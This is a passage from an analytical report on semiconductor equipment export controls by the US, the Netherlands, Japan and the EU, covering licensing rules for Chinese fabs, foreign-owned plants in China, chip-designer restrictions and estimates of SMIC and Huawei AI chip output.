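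The reason also doesn't explain the list. South Korea belongs to the same regimes and has export control laws, but isn't on the list. The list also omits Taiwan and Israel, which have their own toolmakers, and Singapore and Malaysia, where American and European toolmakers own large factories. Diplomacy probably explains the selection better, since Japan and the Netherlands had already introduced their own controls.

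A country outside the list can qualify for an exemption from the destination-based rule if it has equivalent controls. It must put the tool on its own control list and review licence applications under the same policy as the United States. If South Korea listed an advanced etcher but was willing to approve sales that BIS would refuse, its companies would still need US licences. The 33 listed countries don't have to meet this test.

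The licence exception for countries with equivalent controls applies to EUV masks and certain etchers. It covers shipments to and among countries that have adopted similar technical thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a table of which countries qualify for which items.

### One tool, three sellers

Suppose a Footnote 5 fab in Shanghai wants a machine that deposits dense carbon films, which falls under 3B993.d.3. Three companies offer equivalent machines. All three machines were made outside the United States and contain chips made in Taiwan with American equipment, so all are subject to the EAR.

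The first offer is from an American company's factory in Malaysia. The company needs a licence because neither Malaysia nor the United States is on the list of 33 countries. The United States has no need to exempt itself from rules about foreign-made goods, but because it is not on the list, American-owned factories in much of Asia get no exemption.

A Dutch company shipping this kind of machine from the Netherlands doesn't need a US licence. It probably doesn't need a Dutch one either, because the Netherlands doesn't appear to control such machines.

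A Korean company shipping from South Korea needs a US licence unless its own government has equivalent controls on the machine. If the company points out in its application that the Dutch machine does the same job and needs no licence, BIS would normally review the application case by case, unless the fab's entry on the Entity List sets a different policy.

The result changes with the type of deposition machine and the place it ships from:

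| Machine for the Footnote 5 fab | American firm, from Malaysia | Dutch firm, from the Netherlands | Dutch firm, from Singapore | Korean firm, from South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced, in 3B001.d | Licence | None | Licence | Licence, unless Korea has equivalent controls |
| Carbon film, in 3B993.d.3 | Licence | None | Licence | Licence, unless Korea has equivalent controls |
| Ordinary, in 3B991 | Licence | None | None | None |

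The table shows only the licences that the foreign direct product rules require. The Singapore column matters because ASM International builds much of its equipment there. As the bottom row shows, American companies are at a disadvantage because their Malaysian factories need a licence to sell an ordinary machine to a Footnote 5 fab, while Dutch and Korean competitors can sell one without a licence.

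The Dutch company also loses its exemption if it sells the carbon-film machine from inside China. An in-country transfer of a 3B993 tool to a Footnote 5 entity needs a licence even when the seller's parent company is Dutch. This could affect a machine that the company leased to one Chinese fab and later wants to transfer to another.

BIS estimated that the two rules, the new red flags and the HBM controls would together add only 75 licence applications a year. One likely reason for the small number is the exemptions. Another is that companies often don't apply for licences they expect BIS to refuse.

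### The Dutch controls

The Netherlands was already controlling EUV scanners under the Wassenaar list, and has not allowed ASML to ship one to China. In 2023 it added national controls through a ministerial regulation, which took effect on 1 September. The regulation covers:

- immersion scanners with a single-machine overlay of 1.5 nm or less
- EUV pellicles and the equipment for making them
- machines for growing silicon or silicon germanium crystal layers
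- atomic-layer deposition machines for the metals that set a transistor's switching voltage
- machines that fill narrow gaps between wires with a low-k insulator

The selection fits what ASML and ASM International make. Exporters need a Dutch licence for any destination outside the EU, so the regulation doesn't single out China. In January 2024, however, ASML executives quoted in Mint's *US-China tech war* said they didn't expect to get licences that year to ship the NXT:2000i or later models to China. They expected the restrictions to reduce ASML's core equipment sales there by 10% to 15%.

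The older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i have an overlay above 1.5 nm, so the 2023 regulation left them out. But BIS's October 2023 rule introduced the zero de minimis limit for this class of scanner, so ASML needed a US licence to ship one to an advanced Chinese logic fab.

The Netherlands extended its own controls to both models from 7 September 2024. Because the US limit doesn't apply when the exporting country has its own controls on the scanner, ASML now seeks approval from the Dutch government instead of the US government. The Dutch requirement is formally broader, since it covers fabs making car chips as well as those making processors. But the Dutch government may be more willing than BIS to approve sales.

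In April 2025, the Netherlands added certain measuring and inspection machines to its export controls. ASML, which makes both, said it didn't expect any further effect on its business.

In November 2026 Dutch ministers objected to the MATCH Act, a US bill that would press allies to adopt tighter controls. The government insisted that export control must remain a national prerogative, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament the Netherlands "will not be dictated to".

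### The Japanese controls

Japan's controls on 23 items took effect on 23 July 2023. They cover eleven kinds of deposition equipment, four lithography items, three kinds of etcher, three kinds of cleaning machine, and one kind each of annealing and inspection machine. The longer list reflects Japan's broader equipment industry.

Japan's list doesn't name China either. Exporters can use a general licence for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, but need individual approval for China. In 2024, Japan added electron microscopes for imaging chips and technology for gate-all-around transistors, along with quantum items. The United States added similar controls that September.

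### Where the lists differ

Many of Japan's items closely match paragraphs that BIS added to 3B001 in October 2023. BIS went further in December 2024 with controls on etchers for HBM, more deposition machines and many kinds of measuring equipment.

| Tool | US entry | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners, overlay up to 1.5 nm | 3B001.f.1.b | From 2023 | From 2023 |
| Immersion scanners, overlay above 1.5 and up to 2.4 nm | 3B993.f.1 | From 2024 | Probably from 2023 |
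| Silicon germanium crystal growth | 3B001.a.4 | From 2023 | From 2023 |
| Cobalt deposition | 3B001.d | Not in the national measures | From 2023 |
| Vacuum annealing of metal wiring | 3B993.o.1 | Not in the national measures | From 2023 |
| Measuring and inspecting wafers | 3B993.q, 3B994.q | Some, from 2025 | Not among the 23 items |
| Etching vias for HBM | 3B001.c.4 | Not in the national measures | Not among the 23 items |

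The entry for Japan's less accurate scanners is an inference from a footnote to the zero de minimis limit, where BIS cites Japan's control on immersion lithography as if that control met the condition for an exemption.

Some missing entries matter little because the country that left them out doesn't make those tools. The gap for HBM matters more because Tokyo Electron has long experience with plasma etchers, so a Japanese machine for through-silicon vias could be a realistic substitute for an American one.

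#### Components

The Dutch and Japanese lists mainly cover particular machines and parts designed for them. Neither has a rule as broad as the US one on supplying listed items to Chinese toolmakers. Japanese companies are major suppliers of valves, gas controllers and ceramic parts, and German companies make precision optics and lasers. Many of these components have other uses, so controlling them by description alone would be difficult.

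#### Servicing

Advanced machines need regular repairs, replacement parts and software updates. A Dutch licence requirement can cover parts, software and technology when they leave the EU, but it has much less effect on an engineer already in China who repairs a machine with parts from a local warehouse. The United States restricts what its citizens and residents can do at advanced Chinese fabs, but a Dutch or Japanese engineer can often do the same work.

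IO+ reports that yields at Chinese fabs would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. It doesn't give the basis for that estimate, and a fab with a good stock of parts and experienced staff might maintain its yields for longer. Still, restricting servicing is one of the few controls that could affect machines China already has.

#### Named buyers

The Dutch and Japanese list-based controls depend on the machine being sold, while US controls under 3B993 and 3B994 depend largely on the buyer. A Chinese fab making only 28 nm chips may therefore need Dutch approval for an NXT:1980i that would not need a BIS licence. A Footnote 5 fab can buy an unlisted machine from the Netherlands or Japan, even though an American company would need a licence to supply the same machine.

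Both governments can sometimes require licences for unlisted goods, particularly when the goods might contribute to weapons. Japan also publishes a list of foreign end users that raise such concerns. Neither country has a direct equivalent of Footnote 5.

The lists still allow a large trade with China. China accounted for about half of Tokyo Electron's revenue in mid-2024, a year after Japan's controls began. According to IO+, ASML earned 33% of its €32.7 billion revenue there in 2025, or nearly €11 billion. Much of this equipment was for older kinds of chip, so the sales aren't evidence that the controls failed. Japan and the Netherlands could lose a lot of this revenue under broader controls.

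### Why Wassenaar didn't do this

The United States, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea all belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, where they could agree a common list. But any of its 42 members, including Russia, can block a new item, and Russia's relations with most of the others collapsed after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

In its September 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited both national security and regional stability as reasons for controlling the new items because the Wassenaar Arrangement hadn't adopted those controls. When Wassenaar adopts a control, BIS generally cites national security but not regional stability. US law still requires the government to seek Wassenaar's adoption of the new controls.

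Wassenaar would have been a weak tool even without Russia. It replaced a Cold War committee called CoCom, in which the United States and its allies could veto one another's sales to the Soviet bloc. Wassenaar members have no such veto. They agree on which items to control, but each government decides which exports to allow, so two members can list the same etcher and make opposite decisions about selling it to the same Chinese fab. Taiwan, Israel, Singapore and Malaysia aren't members.

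Governments have increasingly adopted export controls that the Wassenaar Arrangement failed to agree on. In November 2025, the EU did this by adding several kinds of chipmaking equipment, including certain etchers and deposition machines, to its common list. This extended the controls to all 27 member states, so a toolmaker can't avoid them by exporting from another EU country. But each member state still makes its own licensing decisions.

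## Which fabs may receive the tools

An exporter needs a licence from BIS if the tool's destination, its intended use at the fab or the buyer triggers a requirement. If more than one does, the strictest review policy usually decides the outcome. Under these rules, TSMC can usually buy an advanced American etcher for a fab in Taiwan, but SMIC usually can't buy the same machine for a fab in China, even if that fab makes much older chips.

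### Destination, end use and end user

Sections 742.4 and 742.6 of the EAR set the destination controls for particular entries on the Commerce Control List. For most of the advanced tools in 3B001, an exporter needs a licence to supply any buyer in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, whatever kind of chip the buyer makes.

The end-use control, in section 744.23, covers far more products. It applies to any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knows the item will be used to develop or produce chips at a facility that makes advanced-node chips in Macau or a D:5 country. This includes EAR99 items, so an exporter may need a licence for an ordinary pump or a drum of solvent. No licence exception can override this requirement, according to BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*.

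An exporter that doesn't know whether a Chinese fab makes advanced-node chips needs a licence to ship it anything in groups B to E of Category 3. That includes the ordinary tools in 3B991, which an unlisted fab could otherwise buy freely. A fab that refuses to discuss its production will therefore find many tools harder to buy.

Section 744.23 also covers chip-design software used for advanced-node chips that a fab in China will make. This restriction does not apply when the software is used for a chip that TSMC will make in Taiwan. It also restricts listed items for building chipmaking tools in China, or for Chinese toolmakers building them elsewhere. For example, an American supplier needs a licence to send listed components to a Malaysian plant where a Chinese company assembles etchers.

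Packaging and testing don't count as production under the advanced-node part of the rule, provided they don't change the chip's technology level. Stacking memory dies arguably does change the level, because dies that are each below the density limit for advanced DRAM can form a stack well above it. BIS invites companies that are unsure to request an advisory opinion.

When BIS reviews licence applications under section 744.23, it presumes denial for Chinese-owned buyers. It presumes approval for buyers with headquarters in the United States or certain partner countries, including South Korea and Taiwan, unless they are majority-owned by a company from Macau or a country in Country Group D:5. It reviews applications case by case if a foreign-made item does the same job and doesn't need a licence under this section.

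The end-user controls depend on the Entity List. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who is on it. The committee adds an organisation by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, according to BIS, so any one department can block a removal. An exporter generally needs a licence to send anything subject to the EAR to a listed chipmaker such as SMIC.

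Companies had asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to name the fabs that make advanced-node chips, because they found it hard to identify them on their own. BIS responded in December 2024 by adding more names to the Entity List and marking some entries with Footnote 5.

BIS also excluded Footnote 5 entities from the end-use rule for advanced fabs, but the Entity List already requires a licence for them. BIS probably did this to protect the exemptions for partner countries. Without the exclusion, a Dutch tool that needs no licence under the Footnote 5 rule might still need one under section 744.23.

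### Limits on help from US persons

Section 744.6 restricts what "US persons" can do with machines that are outside the EAR. The term includes American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies organised under US law, and anyone physically in the United States. Under the eCFR text, they need a licence to ship such a machine to an advanced-node fab in Macau or a D:5 country, help someone else ship it, or install or service it there.

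Days after BIS introduced the rule in October 2022, ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers. A year later, BIS exempted individuals who work for companies based in the United States or certain partner countries. An American engineer at ASML can therefore service a scanner at an advanced Chinese fab without a licence under this section, but would need one to do the same job as an employee of the fab. The rule now mainly keeps Americans from working for Chinese fabs and toolmakers, though it still applies to American companies themselves.

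The rule matters less for American-made tools, which are already subject to the EAR. A company that services one at an advanced fab needs licences for the spare parts, software and controlled technical information it supplies. Nobody may service a tool they know was exported illegally.

### One etcher and five buyers

The hypothetical American etcher described earlier has 24 separately controlled heaters and falls under 3B001.c.1.c. A version with 19 heaters falls under 3B993.c.3. The table shows how BIS would probably treat each version, assuming that SMIC buys through companies on the Entity List and that the exporter knows what each fab makes.

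| Buyer | Requirements that apply to the 24-heater version | Likely result with 24 heaters | Likely result with 19 heaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, in Taiwan | Destination | BIS approves | No licence needed |
| Samsung or SK Hynix, in China | Destination and end use | Allowed if an annual licence covers it | Allowed if an annual licence covers it |
| SMIC plant making 28 nm chips | Destination and Entity List | BIS refuses | Licence needed, and BIS may approve |
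| SMIC plant making 7 nm chips | Destination, Entity List and, unless Footnote 5 applies, end use | BIS refuses | BIS refuses |
| Unlisted Chinese fab making 28 nm chips | Destination | BIS refuses | No licence needed |

TSMC's order needs a licence because 3B001.c.1.c is one of the few tool paragraphs with a worldwide requirement. Samsung and SK Hynix need a licence under the end-use rule, even for the 19-heater version, because their Chinese plants make advanced-node memory.

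SMIC's 28 nm plant doesn't trigger the end-use rule, but SMIC has been on the Entity List since December 2020. At that time, BIS presumed denial for items uniquely required to make chips at 10 nm or below and reviewed everything else case by case. Under that policy, BIS might license the 19-heater etcher for the plant. If the company that owns the plant is also a Footnote 5 entity, a Korean-made equivalent would probably need a US licence too.

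The exporter would need a licence to ship the original etcher to the unlisted fab, and would probably be refused, but needs no licence if five heaters are removed. If the fab later starts making 14 nm chips, however, the exporter would need a licence for the next etcher and for spare parts for the first one.

The SMIC plant making 7 nm chips probably couldn't get American help installing tools either, because the toolmaker would have to supply parts and technical information that need their own licences.

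### Two forms of relief

The Entity List normally rules out licence exceptions, but in December 2024 BIS created one, License Exception Restricted Fabrication Facility (RFF), for listed fabs that make only older chips. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says RFF lets American companies keep serving markets for older technologies. Only one organisation was eligible at first, so it probably preserved little trade.

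The second form of relief is for companies that buy parts from China. Suppose an American toolmaker sends a listed sensor and drawings to a Chinese-owned workshop in Suzhou, which builds a subassembly for the toolmaker's own machines. Section 744.23 would normally require a licence because the workshop is producing components for chipmaking tools in China. The temporary general licence for work directed by companies from the United States or partner countries waives that requirement for certain less restricted parts and equipment.

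This general licence expires on 31 December 2026, and BIS doesn't seem to have announced another extension. Without one, the toolmaker will have to apply for individual licences or move the work. The workshop's Chinese ownership would count against an application, even though the finished parts are for an American company.

### Foreign-owned fabs in China

Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian, at a plant it bought from Intel. TSMC has a logic fab in Nanjing. Until the end of 2025, all three companies were validated end-users, so they could import most American tools without applying for a licence each time. Under the validated end-user programme, BIS vets a company once and then lets it receive specified items at specified sites.

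In its May 2024 list of validated end-users, BIS allowed Samsung's Xi'an plant and SK Hynix's Wuxi plant to receive everything subject to the EAR except EUV equipment and the parts, software and technology specially designed for it. Americans could also help these plants without the licence the US-person rule otherwise required. The Dalian plant, still listed under Intel's name, had a narrower authorisation that included the tools in 3B001. AMEC, a Chinese company that makes etchers, was also a validated end-user and could receive some components for its own machines.

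In 2025, the Commerce Department revoked Samsung's and SK Hynix's status, which it called a "Biden-era loophole", according to The Standard's *SK Hynix conditions new US factory on more US chip equipment exports*. The department said it would license what the companies needed to run their existing fabs, but didn't expect to approve tools that would expand capacity or upgrade technology. TSMC's status also lapsed at the end of the year, according to Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China*.

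BIS's policy on expansion is stricter than the general rule in section 744.23, which sets a presumption of approval for Korean and Taiwanese companies and makes no exception for expansion or upgrades. BIS can still refuse a license despite the presumption, so the policy doesn't necessarily contradict the text, but a Korean company that relied on the text alone would overestimate its chances of approval.

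Samsung and SK Hynix received annual licences for 2026, and TSMC announced one for Nanjing at the start of January. SK Hynix's licences have quantity limits, according to *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026). A validated end-user could order a replacement when a machine broke, but a company with an annual licence has to forecast its needs for the year and may have to apply again if its forecast is too low.

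#### What counts as an upgrade

Samsung is converting its Xi'an plant from flash memory with about 200 layers to 286-layer flash, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips*. Samsung's reported targets are 5,000 wafers a month in December 2026 and 40,000 a month in December 2027. SK Hynix wants to move its Dalian plant from 192 layers to at least 240.

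Samsung says it is following US rules and isn't expanding capacity. That may be true if capacity is measured in wafers. But a chip with 286 layers can store about 40% more data than one with 200 in the same area, so the plant would produce much more memory from the same number of wafers. The conversion also looks like the kind of technology upgrade that the Commerce Department said it wouldn't license. Reuters, which reported the plans, couldn't establish how much equipment US officials had approved. Either BIS is being more flexible than its stated policy, or Samsung can do much of the work with equipment it already has or doesn't need a licence to buy.

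The dispute over Dalian is about a cleanroom that SK Hynix built there in 2023 but left mostly empty when memory prices fell. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, now wants to fill the space with tools. SK Hynix says this wouldn't add capacity because the cleanroom already exists, according to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the company's other argument, that higher output in Dalian would help pay for two plants in New York costing about $45 billion.

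By early November 2026, Solidigm had met Commerce officials nearly ten times since late August. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, maintained that he wouldn't allow more American tools for expansion or upgrades, but the department hadn't formally denied the application, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). The Treasury would also have to waive its restrictions on American investment in China and was waiting for Commerce to decide.

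The Trump administration wants the New York plants, so it may eventually approve more advanced tools for the Korean plants in China in exchange. The argument against approval is that the tools would be hard to recover if relations worsened, while the argument for it is that Chinese competitors gain when the Korean plants fall behind. The Straits Times reports that licensing difficulties have helped YMTC, the Chinese flash memory maker, take market share from the Korean companies.

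#### The position for 2027

In early November, SK Hynix was still negotiating a separate 2027 licence for equipment to maintain the Dalian plant. Samsung and TSMC don't seem to have announced licences for 2027 either. BIS has said it intends to let existing fabs keep running, so it will probably renew the licences, perhaps late. If it doesn't renew them in time, the fabs could continue with the tools and parts they have, but new American shipments would stop.

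### Companies that listed companies own

The Entity List names individual legal entities, so an unlisted, separately incorporated subsidiary can usually buy items its parent can't, although the exporter has to check that the parent isn't the real recipient. On 29 September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule to extend the restrictions to foreign companies in which listed organisations own at least 50%.

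The Affiliates Rule is not in force as of early December 2026. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its export restrictions on rare earths. When the two governments extended the truce, BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The rule will then return automatically unless BIS acts again. BIS's decision probably depends more on the trade talks than on the rule's merits.

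Suppose SMIC owns 51% of an unlisted company with a 28 nm fab. Today, that company could buy the 19-heater etcher without a licence, as long as the fab makes no advanced-node chips and the etcher stays there. Once the Affiliates Rule returns, the company will face the same licence requirement as SMIC. It will also be subject to any rule on foreign-made tools that applies to its listed owner, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). One Footnote 5 owner could therefore bring a fab's Japanese or Korean suppliers under the Footnote 5 rules, subject to the usual country exemptions.

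BIS adds the stakes of listed owners together, so a fab owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another is covered. Coverage also passes down a chain of companies. If SMIC owned 60% of a holding company that owned 50% of a fab, the fab would be covered, even though SMIC's economic share would be only 30%.

National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* notes that control without at least 50% ownership doesn't trigger the rule. SMIC could hold 49% of a fab, appoint most of its board and supply its engineers, and the rule wouldn't automatically apply if unlisted investors owned the rest. Chinese fabs often have local governments and state funds as shareholders, so arranging a new plant's ownership this way may not be difficult. BIS could still add the fab to the Entity List by name.

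Exporters don't entirely agree on whether Red Flag 29 applies during the suspension. The rule introduced this red flag, which requires an exporter that knows a listed organisation owns part of a buyer to find out the size of that stake or apply for a licence. Crowell & Moring says the red flag still applies, but the Federal Register notice says BIS suspended "all changes previously made" by the rule, which would include Red Flag 29. The notice is the better authority, though a listed shareholder is still a good reason to ask who will use a tool.

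### What a fab may make for others

A Chinese company without its own fab could secretly hire TSMC or Samsung, which have the tools to make advanced AI chips and make chips that other companies design. BIS therefore restricts which customers' chips they can export. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on 19 November 2026, tightened these restrictions, though the rule mainly concerns Chinese companies renting AI computing power abroad.

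The rule builds on the January 2025 presumption that advanced logic chips are data-centre chips under 3A090.a. Until November, an exporter could overcome the presumption if the chip's designer was approved or authorised, or if a fab or approved packaging company attested to a low transistor count. Approved designers are companies BIS has accepted individually, while authorised designers qualify temporarily because of where they are based.

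According to National Law Review (2026), the November rule removes the transistor-count route if the designer or its ultimate parent's headquarters is in a Group D:1, D:4 or D:5 country, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers the five named countries likely routes for diverting chips to China.

The rule also adds a licence requirement to section 744.23. A fab or packaging company now needs a licence to export an advanced-node 3A090.a chip to any country, even Germany, if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised.

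Together, the two changes can affect chips that have little to do with AI. Suppose a Malaysian company designs a phone processor with 20 billion transistors and TSMC makes it on a 5 nm process. In October 2026, TSMC could package the chip in Taiwan, attest to its transistor count and export it without a licence under these rules. In December, TSMC couldn't use that route, so BIS would presume that the phone processor is a data-centre chip, and TSMC would generally need a licence to export it unless BIS approved the designer.

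The Malaysian company can't become an authorised designer. Only companies headquartered in Taiwan or certain partner countries qualify, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The law firm notes that Israeli designers of advanced chips don't qualify either, and expects immediate disruption for any that BIS hasn't already approved.

Opening a design office in Germany wouldn't restore the transistor-count route for the Malaysian company, because the office's parent would still be in Malaysia. An American company's design office in Singapore also seems to lose the route, because of the office's location. Fabs therefore have to check the locations of both the design office and the company that ultimately owns it.

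These tests make it harder to use a new shell company in Singapore to order AI chips for a Chinese customer. Fabs still have to trust the designer, because they can check a company's registration more easily than they can discover who is secretly paying for the design. The burden on honest designers depends on how quickly BIS approves them. The speed of approval will soon matter in Taiwan and partner countries too, because designers there will need approval once their authorised status expires.

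## What Chinese fabs have produced under the controls

SMIC has sold 7 nm chips since 2022 without owning an EUV scanner. Its main customer for these chips is Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that designs the Ascend AI processors. In 2026, the two companies will probably produce about a million AI chips that use Chinese-made processors, with total computing power equal to roughly 2% of what Nvidia sells.

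The evidence on SMIC's technology is good, because anyone can buy a Huawei phone and cut open its processor. SMIC doesn't publish output or yields for its advanced processes, so the evidence on quantity is weaker. Outsiders estimate these figures from supply-chain reports, trade data and anonymous sources.

### Phone processors and memory

In 2023, Huawei released a phone with the Kirin 9000s, a processor made on SMIC's second 7 nm process, N+2. TSMC had made the processor's predecessor on a 5 nm process, so Huawei went back a process generation to keep using its own processors.

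SMIC's newest process, N+3, appeared in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), based on a teardown of the chip, describes N+3 as an extension of SMIC's 7 nm process and "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Some observers had expected a true 5 nm process.

*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) gives detailed measurements from a separate teardown by the research firm SemiAnalysis. It compares the Kirin 9030 with a chip made on N6, a late version of TSMC's 7 nm process that uses some EUV.

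| | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Height of a standard logic cell (nm) | 228 | 240 |
| Distance between gates (nm) | 57 | 57 |
| Pitch of the tightest wires (nm) | 32.5 | about 40 |
| Patterning those wires need | Quadruple | Double |
| Transistors per mm² (millions) | 113 | 108 |

SMIC's N+3 process is about 5% denser than TSMC's N6 but about 18% less dense than TSMC's 5 nm process, which has been in production since 2020. To reach that density, SMIC needs two rounds of self-aligned patterning for the tightest wires, while TSMC needs one.

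The finished chip is further behind than its density suggests. Apple's low-power core is 20% faster than Huawei's best core at integer calculations and draws 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the gap partly to SMIC's process and partly to Huawei's core design.

The teardown measurements are the most reliable evidence in this debate. Two competing firms examined the chip and reached compatible conclusions, although SemiAnalysis measured only a few cross-sections. But a teardown can't show how many chips SMIC threw away for each one it sold, or what the chips cost.

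The same teardown found memory from CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, in some of the phones. X-ray measurements were consistent with a density of about 0.3 gigabits per square millimetre. The US threshold for advanced-node DRAM is 0.20, so CXMT is making advanced-node chips in commercial quantities.

### The Ascend AI chips

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, used foreign-made components. TechInsights (2025) analysed one but released the results only to subscribers. According to Notebookcheck, a teardown found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had obtained the dies through a shell company, despite US restrictions.

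The 910C therefore provides little evidence of SMIC's ability to make large AI dies. Its successor, the Ascend 950, is more informative, but no teardown of it seems to be public. Huawei announced the chip without disclosing which foundry would make it or how Huawei would produce the memory, according to Tom's Hardware. The research group Epoch AI infers that SMIC makes the dies on N+3.

Huawei's design choices support that inference. The 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each, while the 950 has two of about 400 mm². Huawei probably made the 950's dies smaller because SMIC's yields on large dies are poor. The best version of the 950 has similar memory bandwidth to Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, but about half the computing performance.

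TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argued in March that N+3 wouldn't be viable for data-centre chips because yields on such large dies would be too low. Epoch AI says Huawei's 950 was already in mass production by then. TechInsights may still be right that the process makes little commercial sense, but Huawei can't buy from TSMC and will accept yields that Nvidia wouldn't.

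### What a 40% yield means

Anonymous industry insiders put the yield of advanced chips made with DUV machines at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%, according to the Hindustan Times. The article doesn't give the size of the chip, which strongly affects yield.

If the 40% yield refers to a 140 mm² phone processor, then under the simple Poisson formula only 7% of 400 mm² dies would work, and mass production of the Ascend 950 would be very difficult. If it refers to the 400 mm² die, the phone processor's yield would be 73%. That is more plausible, since Huawei sells phones in large numbers. It also fits Epoch AI's illustrative assumption of 70% for an earlier Kirin chip of similar size.

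The next table assumes that a wafer holds 140 dies of 400 mm², that each Ascend 950 needs two, and that packaging ruins none.

| Yield | Good dies per wafer | Ascend 950s per wafer | Wafers for a million Ascend 950s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28 | 14 | 71,000 |
| 40% | 56 | 28 | 36,000 |
| 80% | 112 | 56 | 18,000 |

SMIC's disadvantage grows with die size. The defect densities that give yields of 40% and 80% here would give 16% and 64% for an 800 mm² die. A wafer would then produce about 10 good dies at SMIC and 41 at a fab with normal yields.

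Low yields add little to the cost of an Ascend 950 relative to its price. If a processed wafer costs $15,000, the chip's two dies cost about $540 at a 40% yield and $270 at 80%. Epoch AI assumes the better version of the chip sells for around $20,000, so the extra $270 is just over 1% of the price.

The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) is more pessimistic about the 5 nm process that SMIC is developing, estimating costs 40% to 50% above TSMC's and yields as low as 20%. Even if a wafer cost $22,500 and only a fifth of the dies worked, the two dies would cost about $1,600, which Huawei could afford. The bigger problem with a low yield is that SMIC needs more wafers, and therefore more tools, to make the same number of chips.

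### How many AI chips China makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips, each far more powerful. Measured in H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same peak computing performance), Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million. That puts Huawei's output at just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the ends of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges most favorable to Huawei.

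Much of Huawei's output still depends on foreign dies or memory. The table separates the sources using Epoch AI's unit estimates. The last column divides Epoch AI's total among the chips according to their performance.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Processor dies | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Probably SMIC | Chinese, but not HBM | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Largely TSMC | Stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 340,000 |
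| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Probably SMIC | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese firm, XMC | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Probably SMIC | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Without the 910C, Huawei's output falls to about 540,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.3% of Nvidia's. Chips that use Chinese HBM come to only about 0.5%.

If each Nvidia chip has two dies of about 800 mm², TSMC will make nearly 12 million large dies for Nvidia this year. SMIC will make about 2.1 million dies of half that size for the Ascend 950. By area, TSMC's output for Nvidia alone will be about 11 times SMIC's output for the Ascend 950. TSMC's newest process also fits twice as many transistors into the same area.

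These figures are uncertain. The 750,000 figure comes from a press report about Huawei's plans, not a count of shipments. Epoch AI estimated smuggled HBM from unusual jumps in revenue at two Samsung distributors, and calls the result highly speculative. The Wall Street Journal separately reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, which is also a forecast. Still, the estimate would have to be off by a factor of several to change the comparison with Nvidia.

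Other Chinese companies, such as Cambricon, design AI chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's AI computing output, which would put the national total at nearly 5% of Nvidia's. The American Enterprise Institute says China has 1% to 2% of the US-led chip industry's capacity, a broader comparison that probably includes chips for companies such as Google and AMD.

#### The dies from TSMC

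Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through a shell company, according to Epoch AI. Notebookcheck says this gave it enough dies for nearly three million Ascend chips, but that is probably the number of individual dies, and each Ascend 910C uses two. At an assumed $10,000 a wafer, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers, which would hold about 4 million 910C dies. If 70% worked, Huawei would have 2.8 million usable dies, enough for about 1.4 million 910Cs.

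That stock could have supplied almost every Ascend chip Huawei made before the 950. Epoch AI counts about 300,000 of the older 910B, which uses one die, and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025. If a fifth of the dies are lost in packaging, those chips and the 430,000 910Cs it expects in 2026 would require about 3 million dies. SMIC certainly made some of them, but Huawei's shipments up to 2025 aren't good evidence of how many.

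#### High-bandwidth memory

Chinese companies accumulated about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before US restrictions took effect at the end of 2024. At 16 gigabytes per stack, the stockpile held about 208 million gigabytes, about nine times the roughly 23 million gigabytes of Chinese-made HBM in Huawei's 2026 chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

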